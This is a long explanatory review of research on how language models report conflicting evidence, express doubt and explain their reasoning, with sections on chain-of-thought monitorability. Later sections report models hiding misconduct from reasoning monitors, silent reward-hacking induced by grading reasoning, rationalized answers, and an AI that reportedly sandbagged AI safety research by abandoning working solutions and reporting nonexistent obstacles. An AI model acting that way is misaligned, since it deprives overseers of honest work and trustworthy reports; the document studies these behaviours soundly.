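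A blanket instruction to report conflicts produces too many warnings. He et al. told four models to look for conflicts and ask for clarification if they found any. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how many warnings would be justified if 5% of real prompts contained a conflict.

| Model | Disclosed a single conflict without the instruction | Disclosed it with the instruction | False alarms with the instruction | Justified warnings |
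|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 96% | 40% | 11% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 96% | 53% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | 82% | 28% | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4% | 84% | 22% | 17% |

If 50 of 1,000 prompts contained a conflict, GPT-4o would warn about 48 of them, but it would also interrupt the user with false alarms on 380 of the other 950. These are older models, and newer ones may raise fewer false alarms, but a high disclosure rate on prompts that all contain conflicts doesn't show whether they do. Luo and colleagues found that even the models they tested in 2026 sometimes flagged a conflict when the document was correct. They suggest that some of those documents may have contained other errors, in which case the warnings were justified.

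## Training models to report a conflict

Telling a model to look for conflicts produces too many false alarms, so developers might do better to train models to report conflicts well. A bare warning that the sources disagree leaves the user to find the disagreement and work out whether it matters. A useful report has four parts: that a conflict exists, where it lies, what each side implies, and how the model resolved it. For the patient with the stab wound, a model could cover all four in a short answer:

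> Your document recommends draining the space around this patient's lungs, which conflicts with the standard teaching to drain the sac around the heart. The first would be right for a collapsed lung and the second for blood pressing on the heart. I recommend draining the heart sac because the patient's breath sounds are normal, which makes a collapsed lung unlikely.

Researchers who planted the conflict can check the first three parts against it. The fourth part is a self-explanation, so it may be plausible without being faithful.

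### One answer from the document and one from memory

A model can also reveal a conflict by always giving two answers. Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *DisentQA*, trained T5 models with up to 11 billion parameters to answer each question once from a passage in the prompt and once from memory. If the answers differ, the user can see that the passage and the model's memory conflict, and which answer comes from each.

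The training questions came from Google searches, each with a passage that contained the answer. In some examples, the researchers replaced the answer in the passage. For instance, they changed "Ukraine" to "Brazil" in a passage about the country that borders Belarus and Romania, so the correct outputs were "Brazil" from the passage and "Ukraine" from memory. In others, they removed the passage or substituted an unrelated one, and the model had to label the question unanswerable from the passage. Both kinds of example were necessary for the model to separate the two answers. When the researchers left out either kind, the model gave the same answer from the passage and from memory for more than 92% of altered passages.

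The table shows the results for the largest model after training on all the examples. All four rows use the same 1,365 questions.

| Passage | The two answers match | The memory answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.6% | 74.9% |
| Altered | 18.5% | 44.7% |
| None | 0% | 31.1% |
| Unrelated | 0.3% | 30.2% |

If differing answers count as a reported conflict, the model caught about 82% of the altered passages and raised a false alarm on about 6% of the originals.

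But the last column shows that the second answer often doesn't come from memory. An answer from memory should not depend on the passage, yet the second answer was correct 75% of the time with the original passage and only 31% with no passage. The model apparently copied many of its "memory" answers from the passage. The training encouraged this because the correct memory answer was always the dataset's answer, whether or not the model knew it, so copying from an unaltered passage was always right. A user who saw two matching answers might think the model's memory had confirmed the document when the model had only repeated what the document said.

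A better label would be the answer the model gives without a passage. The two answers would then differ more often, sometimes because the model's memory is wrong, but the second would be a true report of what the model would have said.

### Locating the conflict

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, took their labels from the model's own output. They asked GPT-3.5 to write about 50 words on each of 9,083 subjects and treated the text as the model's knowledge. They then created conflicts by replacing a name, date or number in the text, or by swapping the subject for another from the same field. They later gave the model either the original or the edited text and set it three tasks, scoring the first two by F1 and the third by the share of cases where both answers were right.

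| Task | Plain request | Best prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether the text conflicts with what it knows | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Say whether the conflict affects the answer to a given question | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Answer once from the text and once from memory | 3% | 57% | Not tested |

With a plain request, GPT-3.5 almost never raised a false alarm but caught only 14% of the conflicts. The best prompt for the first task asked it to recall information about the subject and then check the text sentence by sentence. Fine-tuning worked even better, even though the training texts were about political science and the test texts about geology. The second task was harder, and it only approximates locating a conflict, because the model doesn't have to point to the conflicting words. The researchers tried GPT-4 only on the third task, where it got both answers right up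 to 66% of the time.

The fine-tuned model caught 93% of the conflicts in the first task and, judging by its precision, raised false alarms on about 2% of the unedited texts. If 50 of 1,000 real prompts contained a conflict and these rates held, it would give about 47 justified warnings and 21 false ones. The ratio would have been much worse for He and colleagues' models when they were told to look for conflicts, with at most 17% of warnings justified.

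The rates probably wouldn't hold for real documents, though, because these contain many facts that a model has never seen and might mistake for conflicts, whereas the unedited texts were GPT-3.5's own writing. The edits were also crude. A text that describes one rock under the name of another may look odd to any reader, so a model could learn to spot such oddities without using its own knowledge. To test this, researchers could fine-tune a second model on the same examples and see whether it detects GPT-3.5's conflicts equally well. The plausible medical errors in Luo and colleagues' documents would be a harder test. Even a perfect score would show only that the model can recognize a conflict when asked, not that it would disclose one unprompted.

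### Steering towards all the evidence

Yang and colleagues, whose probes detected conflicts between documents, also used steering to counteract models' reliance on the first piece of evidence. They recorded a model's activations after it had read all the evidence together, and again after it had read each piece alone. If *c* is the average activation for the combined evidence and μ the average for the separate pieces, the steering direction at each layer is

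$$u = \frac{\mu - c}{\lVert \mu - c \rVert}$$

Adding *u* to the activations while the model writes should make its activity more like an even mixture of the separate pieces. The method requires access to the network but no labels or retraining.

On questions with one right answer, steering raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 19.5% to 38.7% for conflicts over dates and from 24.8% to 37.0% for conflicts between lines of reasoning. It raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy by only about one percentage point on dates but by 10 points on reasoning. For summaries, the researchers scored how unevenly a response drew on the evidence, from 0 for equal use to 100 for reliance on a single piece. When documents described different people with the same name, steering lowered the score from 41.5 to 30.8 for Llama and from 39.8 to 28.8 for gpt-oss-20b.

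Yang and colleagues conclude that correcting the bias towards early evidence produced these gains. Their comparison with another steering method makes this less certain. That method makes a model rely more on its prompt as a whole, and it achieved most of the same improvement for Llama on dates, raising accuracy to 34.7%. It also did slightly better than their own method for gpt-oss-20b on dates.

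A model can answer accurately or use evidence evenly without mentioning the conflict. For example, it can draw equally on two documents and merge them into a smooth compromise, as many models did with opposed personas in Lee and colleagues' study. Steering may help a model resolve a conflict, but these results don't show whether it helps the user learn that there was one.

### Explaining why answers vary

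When a model gives different answers to the same question, the user needs to know what the alternatives are. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SaySelf*, trained a model to describe them in a single response. Their method builds its training examples from the model's own answers:

1. The model answers each of 90,000 HotpotQA questions 100 times, with written reasoning.
2. A program groups similar responses and keeps one from each group. It drops any question for which none of these is correct.
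3. The correct response becomes the example answer. Its confidence label is the share of the 100 responses in its group, rounded to a score out of 10.
4. GPT-4 compares the responses from different groups and writes, in the first person, why the model is uncertain.

After fine-tuning on these examples, reinforcement learning rewards the model for accurate confidence. One question depended on where the Howard Centre is. The trained model wrote that the centre was probably in Letchworth, founded in 1903, but might be in Welwyn Garden City, founded in 1920. A user could settle this by looking up the centre's address, but would not have known to do so from a confidence score of 60% alone.

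For Mistral-7B, including explanations in training lowered calibration error on all six test datasets. On HaluEval, a test of whether models invent facts, the error fell from 0.43 to 0.27. Xu and colleagues calculate this error answer by answer, without grouping answers by confidence, so the figures aren't comparable with the usual expected calibration error (ECE). A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence would score 0.48 on their measure and 0 on the usual one.

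GPT-4 graded the explanations from 1 to 10 on how well they matched a fresh set of sampled responses. On HotpotQA, the trained model scored 8.3, while the untrained model scored 6.5 when asked to explain its confidence. The trained model scored higher on five of the six datasets. GPT-4 had also written the training explanations, so it may have favored its own style, but its grades agreed closely with human ones (a rank correlation of 0.89). People can judge these explanations better than most other kinds because they can read the sampled responses. But they can confirm only that an explanation describes how the responses differ, not that it describes why the network produces them.

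Step 2 also removes any question on which the model repeats the same misconception 100 times, because none of those responses is correct. The model therefore never practices expressing doubt on the questions it always gets wrong.

### A stricter test of such summaries

Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *SelfReflect*, doubt that a language model grading these summaries can detect subtle errors. They propose that a good summary should let a reader predict the summarized model's further answers as well as the sampled answers would.

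The test samples 50 answers to a question and then a new one, *B*, from which it hides one word. A judge model guesses the hidden word twice, once after reading the summary *s* and once after reading the 50 answers *a*. The score is the average distance between its two sets of probabilities:

$$\text{distance} = \mathbb{E}\Big[W_1\big(p(B_i \mid q, s, B_{-i}),\; p(B_i \mid q, a, B_{-i})\big)\Big]$$

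Here *q* is the question, *B*<sub>i</sub> the hidden word and *B*<sub>−i</sub> the rest of the answer. *W*<sub>1</sub> measures how much probability would have to move between words to make the two sets equal. Suppose the 50 answers lead the judge to complete "The treaty dates from ..." with 1912 at 70% and 1913 at 30%. If the summary mentions only 1912, the judge might give that year 99%, for a distance of 0.29. If the summary is "probably 1912, possibly 1913", the judge might give 75% and 25%, for a distance of 0.05.

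This test needs no human-written labels because it uses the model's own samples as the reference. Like other measures based on sampling, it can't detect a mistake that the model repeats every time.

Kirchhof and colleagues tested 20 models and found that none could summarize its own range of answers in one attempt. Prompting, written reasoning and two kinds of fine-tuning all failed. The outputs looked like summaries, but they mentioned arbitrary alternatives rather than the answers the model gave when sampled. However, models could write accurate summaries when the researchers sampled several answers and put them in the prompt.

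This casts doubt on SaySelf's high grades but doesn't refute them, because the two studies used different training and scores. Running the hidden-word test on a model trained with SaySelf would show how much of its apparent success is real. Until then, a developer who wants to tell users about disagreement among a model's answers has good reason to sample several answers and have the model summarize them. This takes more computation, but it doesn't depend on self-knowledge because the model can read the answers it summarizes.

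### Rewarding disclosure that nobody asked for

Few studies appear to have trained models to disclose conflicts unasked and reported false alarms as well as hits. Neeman and colleagues report similar figures, but their model always gives two answers, so it never has to decide whether a conflict is worth mentioning. *ConflictScore* (2026) checks each claim in a response against each source document to see whether the response acknowledges conflicting evidence. It found that prompting models to be balanced helped only a little, and it suggests that its score could support conflict-aware training in future. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) studies a related behavior, whether models disclose their own failures, and reports that it is unstable under reinforcement learning. If the same is true of conflict disclosure, later training could undo it.

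Confidence training has a much larger literature than conflict reporting. Besides R-Tuning, LACIE, RLCR and CalibSFT, it includes *ConfTuner* (2025), which trains models to state their confidence in words or numbers, and *KnowRL* (2025), which rewards models for judging correctly what they know. One likely reason is that researchers can get confidence labels automatically from questions with known answers. But to reward models for reporting a conflict, they have to know whether each prompt contains one and whether the user would want to hear about it.

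Developers also have to choose how many training prompts contain a conflict. Suppose a justified warning earns 1 point, a false alarm loses 1 point and silence earns 0. The model then gains on average by warning whenever a conflict is more than 50% likely. If half of the training prompts contain a conflict but only 5% of real prompts do, the model will warn too readily. Signs that make a conflict 80% likely in training (odds of 4 to 1) make it only about 17% likely in real use (odds of 4 to 19). Training on a realistic share of conflicts would avoid this, as would raising the penalty for a false alarm to 19 points.

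Such a reward would still depend only on whether the model gives a warning. To check how the model resolved the conflict, researchers could change the fact it cites as its reason and rerun the question. In the stab-wound example, they could change the breath sounds on the injured side from normal to absent. If the model still recommended draining the heart sac, its answer probably didn't depend on the breath sounds.

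## What ordinary use and developers' reports show

In most tests so far, researchers planted what the model should have mentioned, such as a hint or a contradiction, and models may behave differently when nothing is planted. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of how often six models wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions OpenAI examined from real use of Codex, its programming tool.

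Watching models on ordinary tasks reduces this problem and can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. But when a model does something odd, the true cause is usually unknown, because there is no planted hint to remove. Researchers have to infer the cause or follow up with experiments, as Karvonen and colleagues did with CHIVE.

### Asking the same question both ways round

Some contradictions are informative even without a planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether A exceeds B and, in a separate session, whether B exceeds A, so that the correct answer was yes to one question and no to the other. The 4,834 pairs covered topics such as book lengths, film release dates and the locations of little-known places.

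One question was whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that a place in the Northern Hemisphere can't be south of one in the Southern Hemisphere, and correctly answered no. The same reasoning gives yes when the question is reversed to ask whether the salt flat is south of the river, but the model argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents and answered no again. Across 200 responses to each question, it answered no 99% of the time to the first and 63% to the second. These figures add up to 162%, but they should add up to about 100% if the model's answers are consistent, even when it is unsure.

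Each argument sounds coherent on its own, but applying the first argument's rule to the second question would have given a "yes". The stated reasons therefore can't fully explain both answers. A general bias towards "no" on questions of this form would explain them better, and the model doesn't mention one in either response. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore interpret such contradictions as rationalization, in which a model finds reasons for an answer it already favors.

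Random mistakes can also produce contradictions, so a pair had to meet three conditions to count as unfaithful. Over ten responses to each question, the model had to be right at least 50 percentage points more often on one than on the other. Its answers to the whole group of similar questions had to lean at least 5 points towards yes or no. And that leaning had to favour the wrong answer to the question it did worse on.

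| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% | DeepSeek-V3 | 1.23% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (pretraining only) | 3.25% | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 reasoning tokens | 0.25% |
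| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 reasoning tokens | 0.04% |

These rates are shares of all pairs, so they aren't comparable with hint-test results, which usually count only cases where a hint changed the answer. The Llama version with only pretraining had the higher rate, which suggests that preference training isn't the whole cause.

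The lowest rate is partly due to the model being willing to give no answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet could use up to 1,024 reasoning tokens, at least one of its ten responses gave no clear yes or no on 27% of the questions. With up to 64,000 tokens, this fell to 6.5%, and the model sometimes invented facts to support an answer.

Ambiguous questions are a bigger problem for the low rates. After filtering, a human annotator still judged about 2% of a sample of pairs ambiguous, and nine of the 16 rates in the table are below 2%. Ambiguity could account for all the contradictions in those nine rows, though an ambiguous pair would also have to meet the three conditions. Two checks suggest that ambiguity isn't the main cause overall. The main findings held in six models when the researchers compared latitudes only between places at nearly the same longitude, and vice versa. Allowing models to answer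 "N/A" lowered most rates only slightly. There is therefore good evidence that some models rationalize, but the exact rates for the best models are uncertain.

Arcuschin and colleagues also acknowledge that reversing a question might change which facts the model recalls, such as a film's release date, and that the model might then be reasoning honestly from different facts. Recall can't explain the cases where only the argument changed, which made up a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs across eight models. In a median of 52%, only the facts changed. The researchers suspect that models choose facts to fit the answer, because the facts tend to be right for one question and wrong for the other. But their selection rule makes that pattern likely, since a pair qualifies only if the model does much better on one question. Their probes are better evidence, because they partly detected the leaning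 before the reasoning began.

The same paper found a different failure in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. One problem is to find every *n* for which the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has solutions in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2, and they did not satisfy the equation. It then claimed that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every *n* above 1, although it had not written out any examination. The answer, *n* = 1, was correct, so a reader who checked only the answer would have missed the gap. In a separate session, the same model judged the step invalid.

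### Answer thrashing

A conflict can also appear within a single response. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), a report on the model's capabilities and safety tests, Anthropic describes "answer thrashing", in which the model's reasoning alternates between two answers. In the published example, the model had to find the area of a triangle. Its working led to −½*S* = −12, so *S* = 24. The model repeatedly calculated 24 but kept writing 48, complained in capital letters that it had done so again, and suggested that a demon had possessed it. Its final response derived 24 and then gave the area as 48.

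The proposed cause is a wrong answer key. During training, the model had received a higher reward for answering 48, and Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with wrong answer keys. Its researchers traced the answer back through the network and found that a feature for saying "48" was already active while the model read the problem. A tool that turns internal activity into words also described 48 as the standard answer. These findings are good evidence that the model had memorized 48 while its working produced 24. Anthropic did not see such behavior in ordinary pilot use and expects it to be rare outside training.

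The model's account of the conflict was partly faithful. It correctly reported that it kept writing 48 even though its own calculation gave a different answer, but it attributed this to accident and possession instead of the training that had taught it to answer 48.

The distressed wording doesn't establish that the model was distressed. People write this way when they keep making the same mistake, and a model trained on their writing can reproduce it. Anthropic found that features associated with panic and frustration were active in some of these episodes, which is evidence beyond the wording. But the panic feature was also active in many long chains of thought that expressed no distress, and the frustration feature was active when the model kept repeating steps on an integral without making progress and called the result amazing. Such a feature might represent panic as a subject or style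 of writing, which would help a model continue a panicked text whether or not it feels anything.

In an interview before release, Claude said that thrashing could plausibly be a bad experience. That statement is also a model output, and Anthropic had shown drafts of the system card to some of the interviewed instances. Anthropic says it is uncertain whether concepts such as wellbeing apply to Claude. Its evidence supports a conflict between two answers but doesn't show whether the conflict involves distress.

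Anthropic also had another Claude model score about 2,400 test conversations for signs of tension between incompatible beliefs, drives or values. Opus 4.6 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The scores reflect only what appears in the transcripts, so the newer model may have fewer such conflicts or may express fewer. All of these findings come from the developers themselves, and outsiders can't inspect the training records or the network to check them.

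### How readable developers say the reasoning is

Developers use chains of thought to detect misconduct as well as to understand answers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions. Monitorability requires less than faithfulness, because a monitor may catch a model cheating even if the reasoning doesn't fully explain why it cheated.

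OpenAI's assessment of how well its models' reasoning can be monitored became less favorable within a year. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that monitoring a model's reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone, but that this advantage might be fragile. In March 2026, it still called models' reasoning generally "interpretable and easy to monitor". In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol because Astra was less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what the reasoning contained. The full system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial".

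In one test, OpenAI instructed models to alter their reasoning in specified ways. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that when their reasoning ran to 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. A model that can alter its reasoning on request may not do so unasked. OpenAI says that its findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to avoid detection, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. The company still concluded that developers need ways to audit models besides reading their reasoning.

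The decline continued in some tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the system card quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Some outside experts also worry about Astra's looped Transformer design, which runs text through the same layers of the network repeatedly. Fortune (2026) reports that they fear other companies will take the technique further, until models' reasoning steps are completely opaque to people, though they don't necessarily think it made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

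These claims about Astra are mostly self-reported. A company has little commercial reason to exaggerate a problem with its own product, which makes the reported decline more credible, but outsiders can't fully check its size. OpenAI has released some of its monitorability tests, but other tests rely on private or restricted data. Arcuschin and colleagues had to leave OpenAI's reasoning models out of their study because OpenAI doesn't publish the raw reasoning. Independent measurement would matter more under an OpenAI proposal, described in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), that would require companies to meet criteria focused on monitorability before their models pass a first limit on capability.

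A partly independent result comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In a simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. According to Exame, the reviewer missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Plausible explanations in the reasoning may have led it to accept the actions, but OpenAI's system card doesn't explain the increase or give the number of records. The two models may also miss the same problems because they come from the same family. The institute had to use an OpenAI model as the reviewer because OpenAI had temporarily allowed only its own models to process the full reasoning. Exame notes that in other tests, access to the reasoning helped monitors find problems.

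According to the statement quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI's researchers noticed while using Astra that it sometimes abandoned working solutions or reported nonexistent obstacles when it worked on AI safety research. In most of these sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less. The researchers then gave it matched programming tasks, presented either as safety research or as work on improving AI capabilities. It completed about 10% of the hidden requirements under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. This is good evidence that the framing affected the work, but it doesn't establish a motive. Marcus Williams, commenting on the results, says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He suggests that the model may find the tasks questionable but avoid openly refusing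 them.

### Keeping the reasoning from graders

Developers could try to make a model's reasoning more honest by having an automatic grader penalize signs of misconduct in it during reinforcement learning. OpenAI avoids this because the penalty may train the model to omit those signs. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a program that passes a set of tests. An honest repair passes 40% of the time and cheating always passes, but the grader subtracts 1 point if the reasoning reveals the cheating. The model then averages 0.4 points for honest repairs, 0 for cheating that its reasoning reveals, and 1 for cheating that its reasoning leaves out.

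| What the model does | Average reward from the tests alone | Average reward with the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to repair the program honestly | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cheats and says so in its reasoning | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats without saying so | 1 | 1 |

Training with the tests alone favors cheating but gives the model no reason to hide it. Adding the grader makes silent cheating the best strategy, so the developer still has a cheating model but has lost the evidence. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* states that the company's earlier research showed that this can happen. Guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026, which cover only reinforcement learning, advise against letting automated graders see the reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

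Excluding the reasoning from the reward removes one incentive to conceal, but it doesn't make the reasoning faithful. In Anthropic's experiment with rewarded hints, the reward depended only on the answer, and the model still rarely mentioned the hints. Not all developers follow this practice. DeepSeek's harmlessness reward for R1 covered the reasoning as well as the answer.

OpenAI tries to keep graders from seeing models' reasoning during training, but it discovered that they had seen it in some runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research mostly agreed with this analysis in an outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

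Anthropic has made similar errors. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* cites Anthropic's report that about 8% of chains of thought were visible to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The same technical error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A developer's stated policy therefore doesn't establish that a model's reasoning developed without pressure from the reward function.

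A strict ban on grading the reasoning would also rule out some attempts to make it more faithful, such as Counterfactual Simulation Training, in which hiding an influence can lower the reward.

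## Whether explanations and expressions of doubt help readers

A developer monitoring a model wants its reasoning to expose misconduct, while a chatbot user mostly needs to know whether to accept the answer. A faithful explanation may not help the user decide, and an unfaithful one can help if it contains a mistake the user notices. Researchers have to run studies with people to find out which explanations and warnings improve decisions.

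### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

An explanation or a warning helps if it leads people to rely on the model when it is right and not when it is wrong. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 questions, 70 of them correctly, and a reader decides whether to accept each answer.

| What the reader sees | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
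| Answer only | 56 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 56 + 18 = 74 |
| Answer and explanation | 63 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 63 + 6 = 69 |

With explanations, the reader accepts 87 answers instead of 68, so a survey would probably record more trust. But the reader makes fewer correct decisions. If *a* is the share of answers that are right, and the two Δs are the increases in the shares of right and wrong answers that the reader accepts, the change in correct decisions is

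$$a\,\Delta_{\text{right}} - (1-a)\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}} = 0.7 \times 0.10 - 0.3 \times 0.40 = -0.05$$

With a model that is right 90% of the time, the same two increases would improve decisions by 5 percentage points. In three of the main experiments, half of the model's answers were wrong by design, so accepting too many answers did more harm than it would with a more accurate model.

### Explanations and visible reasoning

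Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions with answers from a fictional model. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers less than explanations did, but reduced agreement with wrong ones.

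A chain of thought might help readers more than an ordinary explanation because it can reveal where the model went wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tested this with 125 high-school graduates and problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam (*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, 2026). Most of the problems were too hard for the participants to solve. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly. Different groups saw different explanations.

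| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| R1's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this contrast, because R1's reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. It therefore widened the gap between the two as much as the two-sided arguments did. Acceptance of wrong answers was lowest with the two-sided arguments, but each group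 judged only about 100 wrong answers, and a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance.

The participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of R1's own reasoning. Yet a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written the arguments after R1 had answered. The participants therefore gave the best ratings to text that played no part in producing the answer, mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one.

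People also don't always prefer the format that best helps them find mistakes. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, with errors planted in some of it. The most popular format set out a plan and then carried it out. People located 57.1% of the planted errors in that format and 95.5% in plain step-by-step reasoning. They also wrongly reported errors in 19.2% of the correct examples with a plan and 7.7% of the plain ones. These last two rates are uncertain because they would match only 5 and 2 false reports out of 26. The difference in locating errors is larger and less likely to be chance. However, finding a faulty step is a different task from deciding whether to accept an answer.

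### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the probability that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78. The estimates of people who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only about 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5. Much of the information the models encoded about their own accuracy evidently did not reach readers through the explanations.

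In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People were more confident in answers with long explanations but no better at telling which answers were right. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". If raters in preference training respond the same way, they will reward length that doesn't help anyone judge the answer.

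### Hedging

People respond strongly to how sure an answer sounds. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants in a simulated trivia task relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 92% of those that began "I'm completely sure it's". They relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's", though the two phrases are similar. Liu and Cohan found that models don't use such phrases consistently, so readers may be responding to differences in wording that are a poor guide to the model's confidence.

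The effect can also depend on the language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) recruited 45 bilingual people per language and measured how often they relied on confident wording. It multiplied this rate by the models' rate of overconfidence to estimate the risk of overreliance, which was nearly 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English. The estimate is not a count of mistakes people made.

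The best evidence that hedging can improve decisions comes from *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024). In this experiment, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Three groups also saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong. For two of these groups, the researchers added a hedge to a random half of the answers. The table shows the estimated share of questions that people answered correctly.

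| What people saw | All questions | Questions the AI got right | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI answers without hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Half hedged impersonally ("It's not clear, but...") | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| Half hedged in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |

The overall improvement from first-person hedges was statistically significant, but the smaller improvement from impersonal hedges was not. Even with first-person hedges, people did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. The group without AI used a web search for 93% of its answers, compared with 19% in the group that saw unhedged answers.

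The hedges were random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They seem to have helped partly by making people more careful in general. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, people in the first-person group still got 43.6% of the questions right, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge.

Hedges also led people to reject correct answers. In the group with impersonal hedges, a hedge raised people's accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right. The gain is 15.2 points and the loss 11.7, so the two balance when the chance that the answer is right is

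$$a = \frac{15.2}{15.2 + 11.7} \approx 0.57$$

By this estimate, an impersonal hedge helps only if the answer is less than about 57% likely to be right, and a first-person hedge only if it is less than roughly 70% likely. These thresholds are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis, and they assume that following a wrong answer is as bad as doubting a right one. If following a wrong medical answer is worse, hedging is worthwhile at higher probabilities too.

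Developers may hesitate to use first-person hedges, the more effective wording, because people who saw them were less willing to use the system. Their willingness averaged 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 among people who saw no hedges.

### Doubt that doesn't lead to a better decision

After the experiment, Steyvers and colleagues also tested what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, by keeping only the ratings where it happened to match. People's estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate.

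The participants mostly lacked the knowledge to correct the model. They gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A warning can therefore help someone recognize a doubtful answer without helping them find a better one. Participants in Kim and colleagues' medical study could search the web, which may be why hedging improved their answers.

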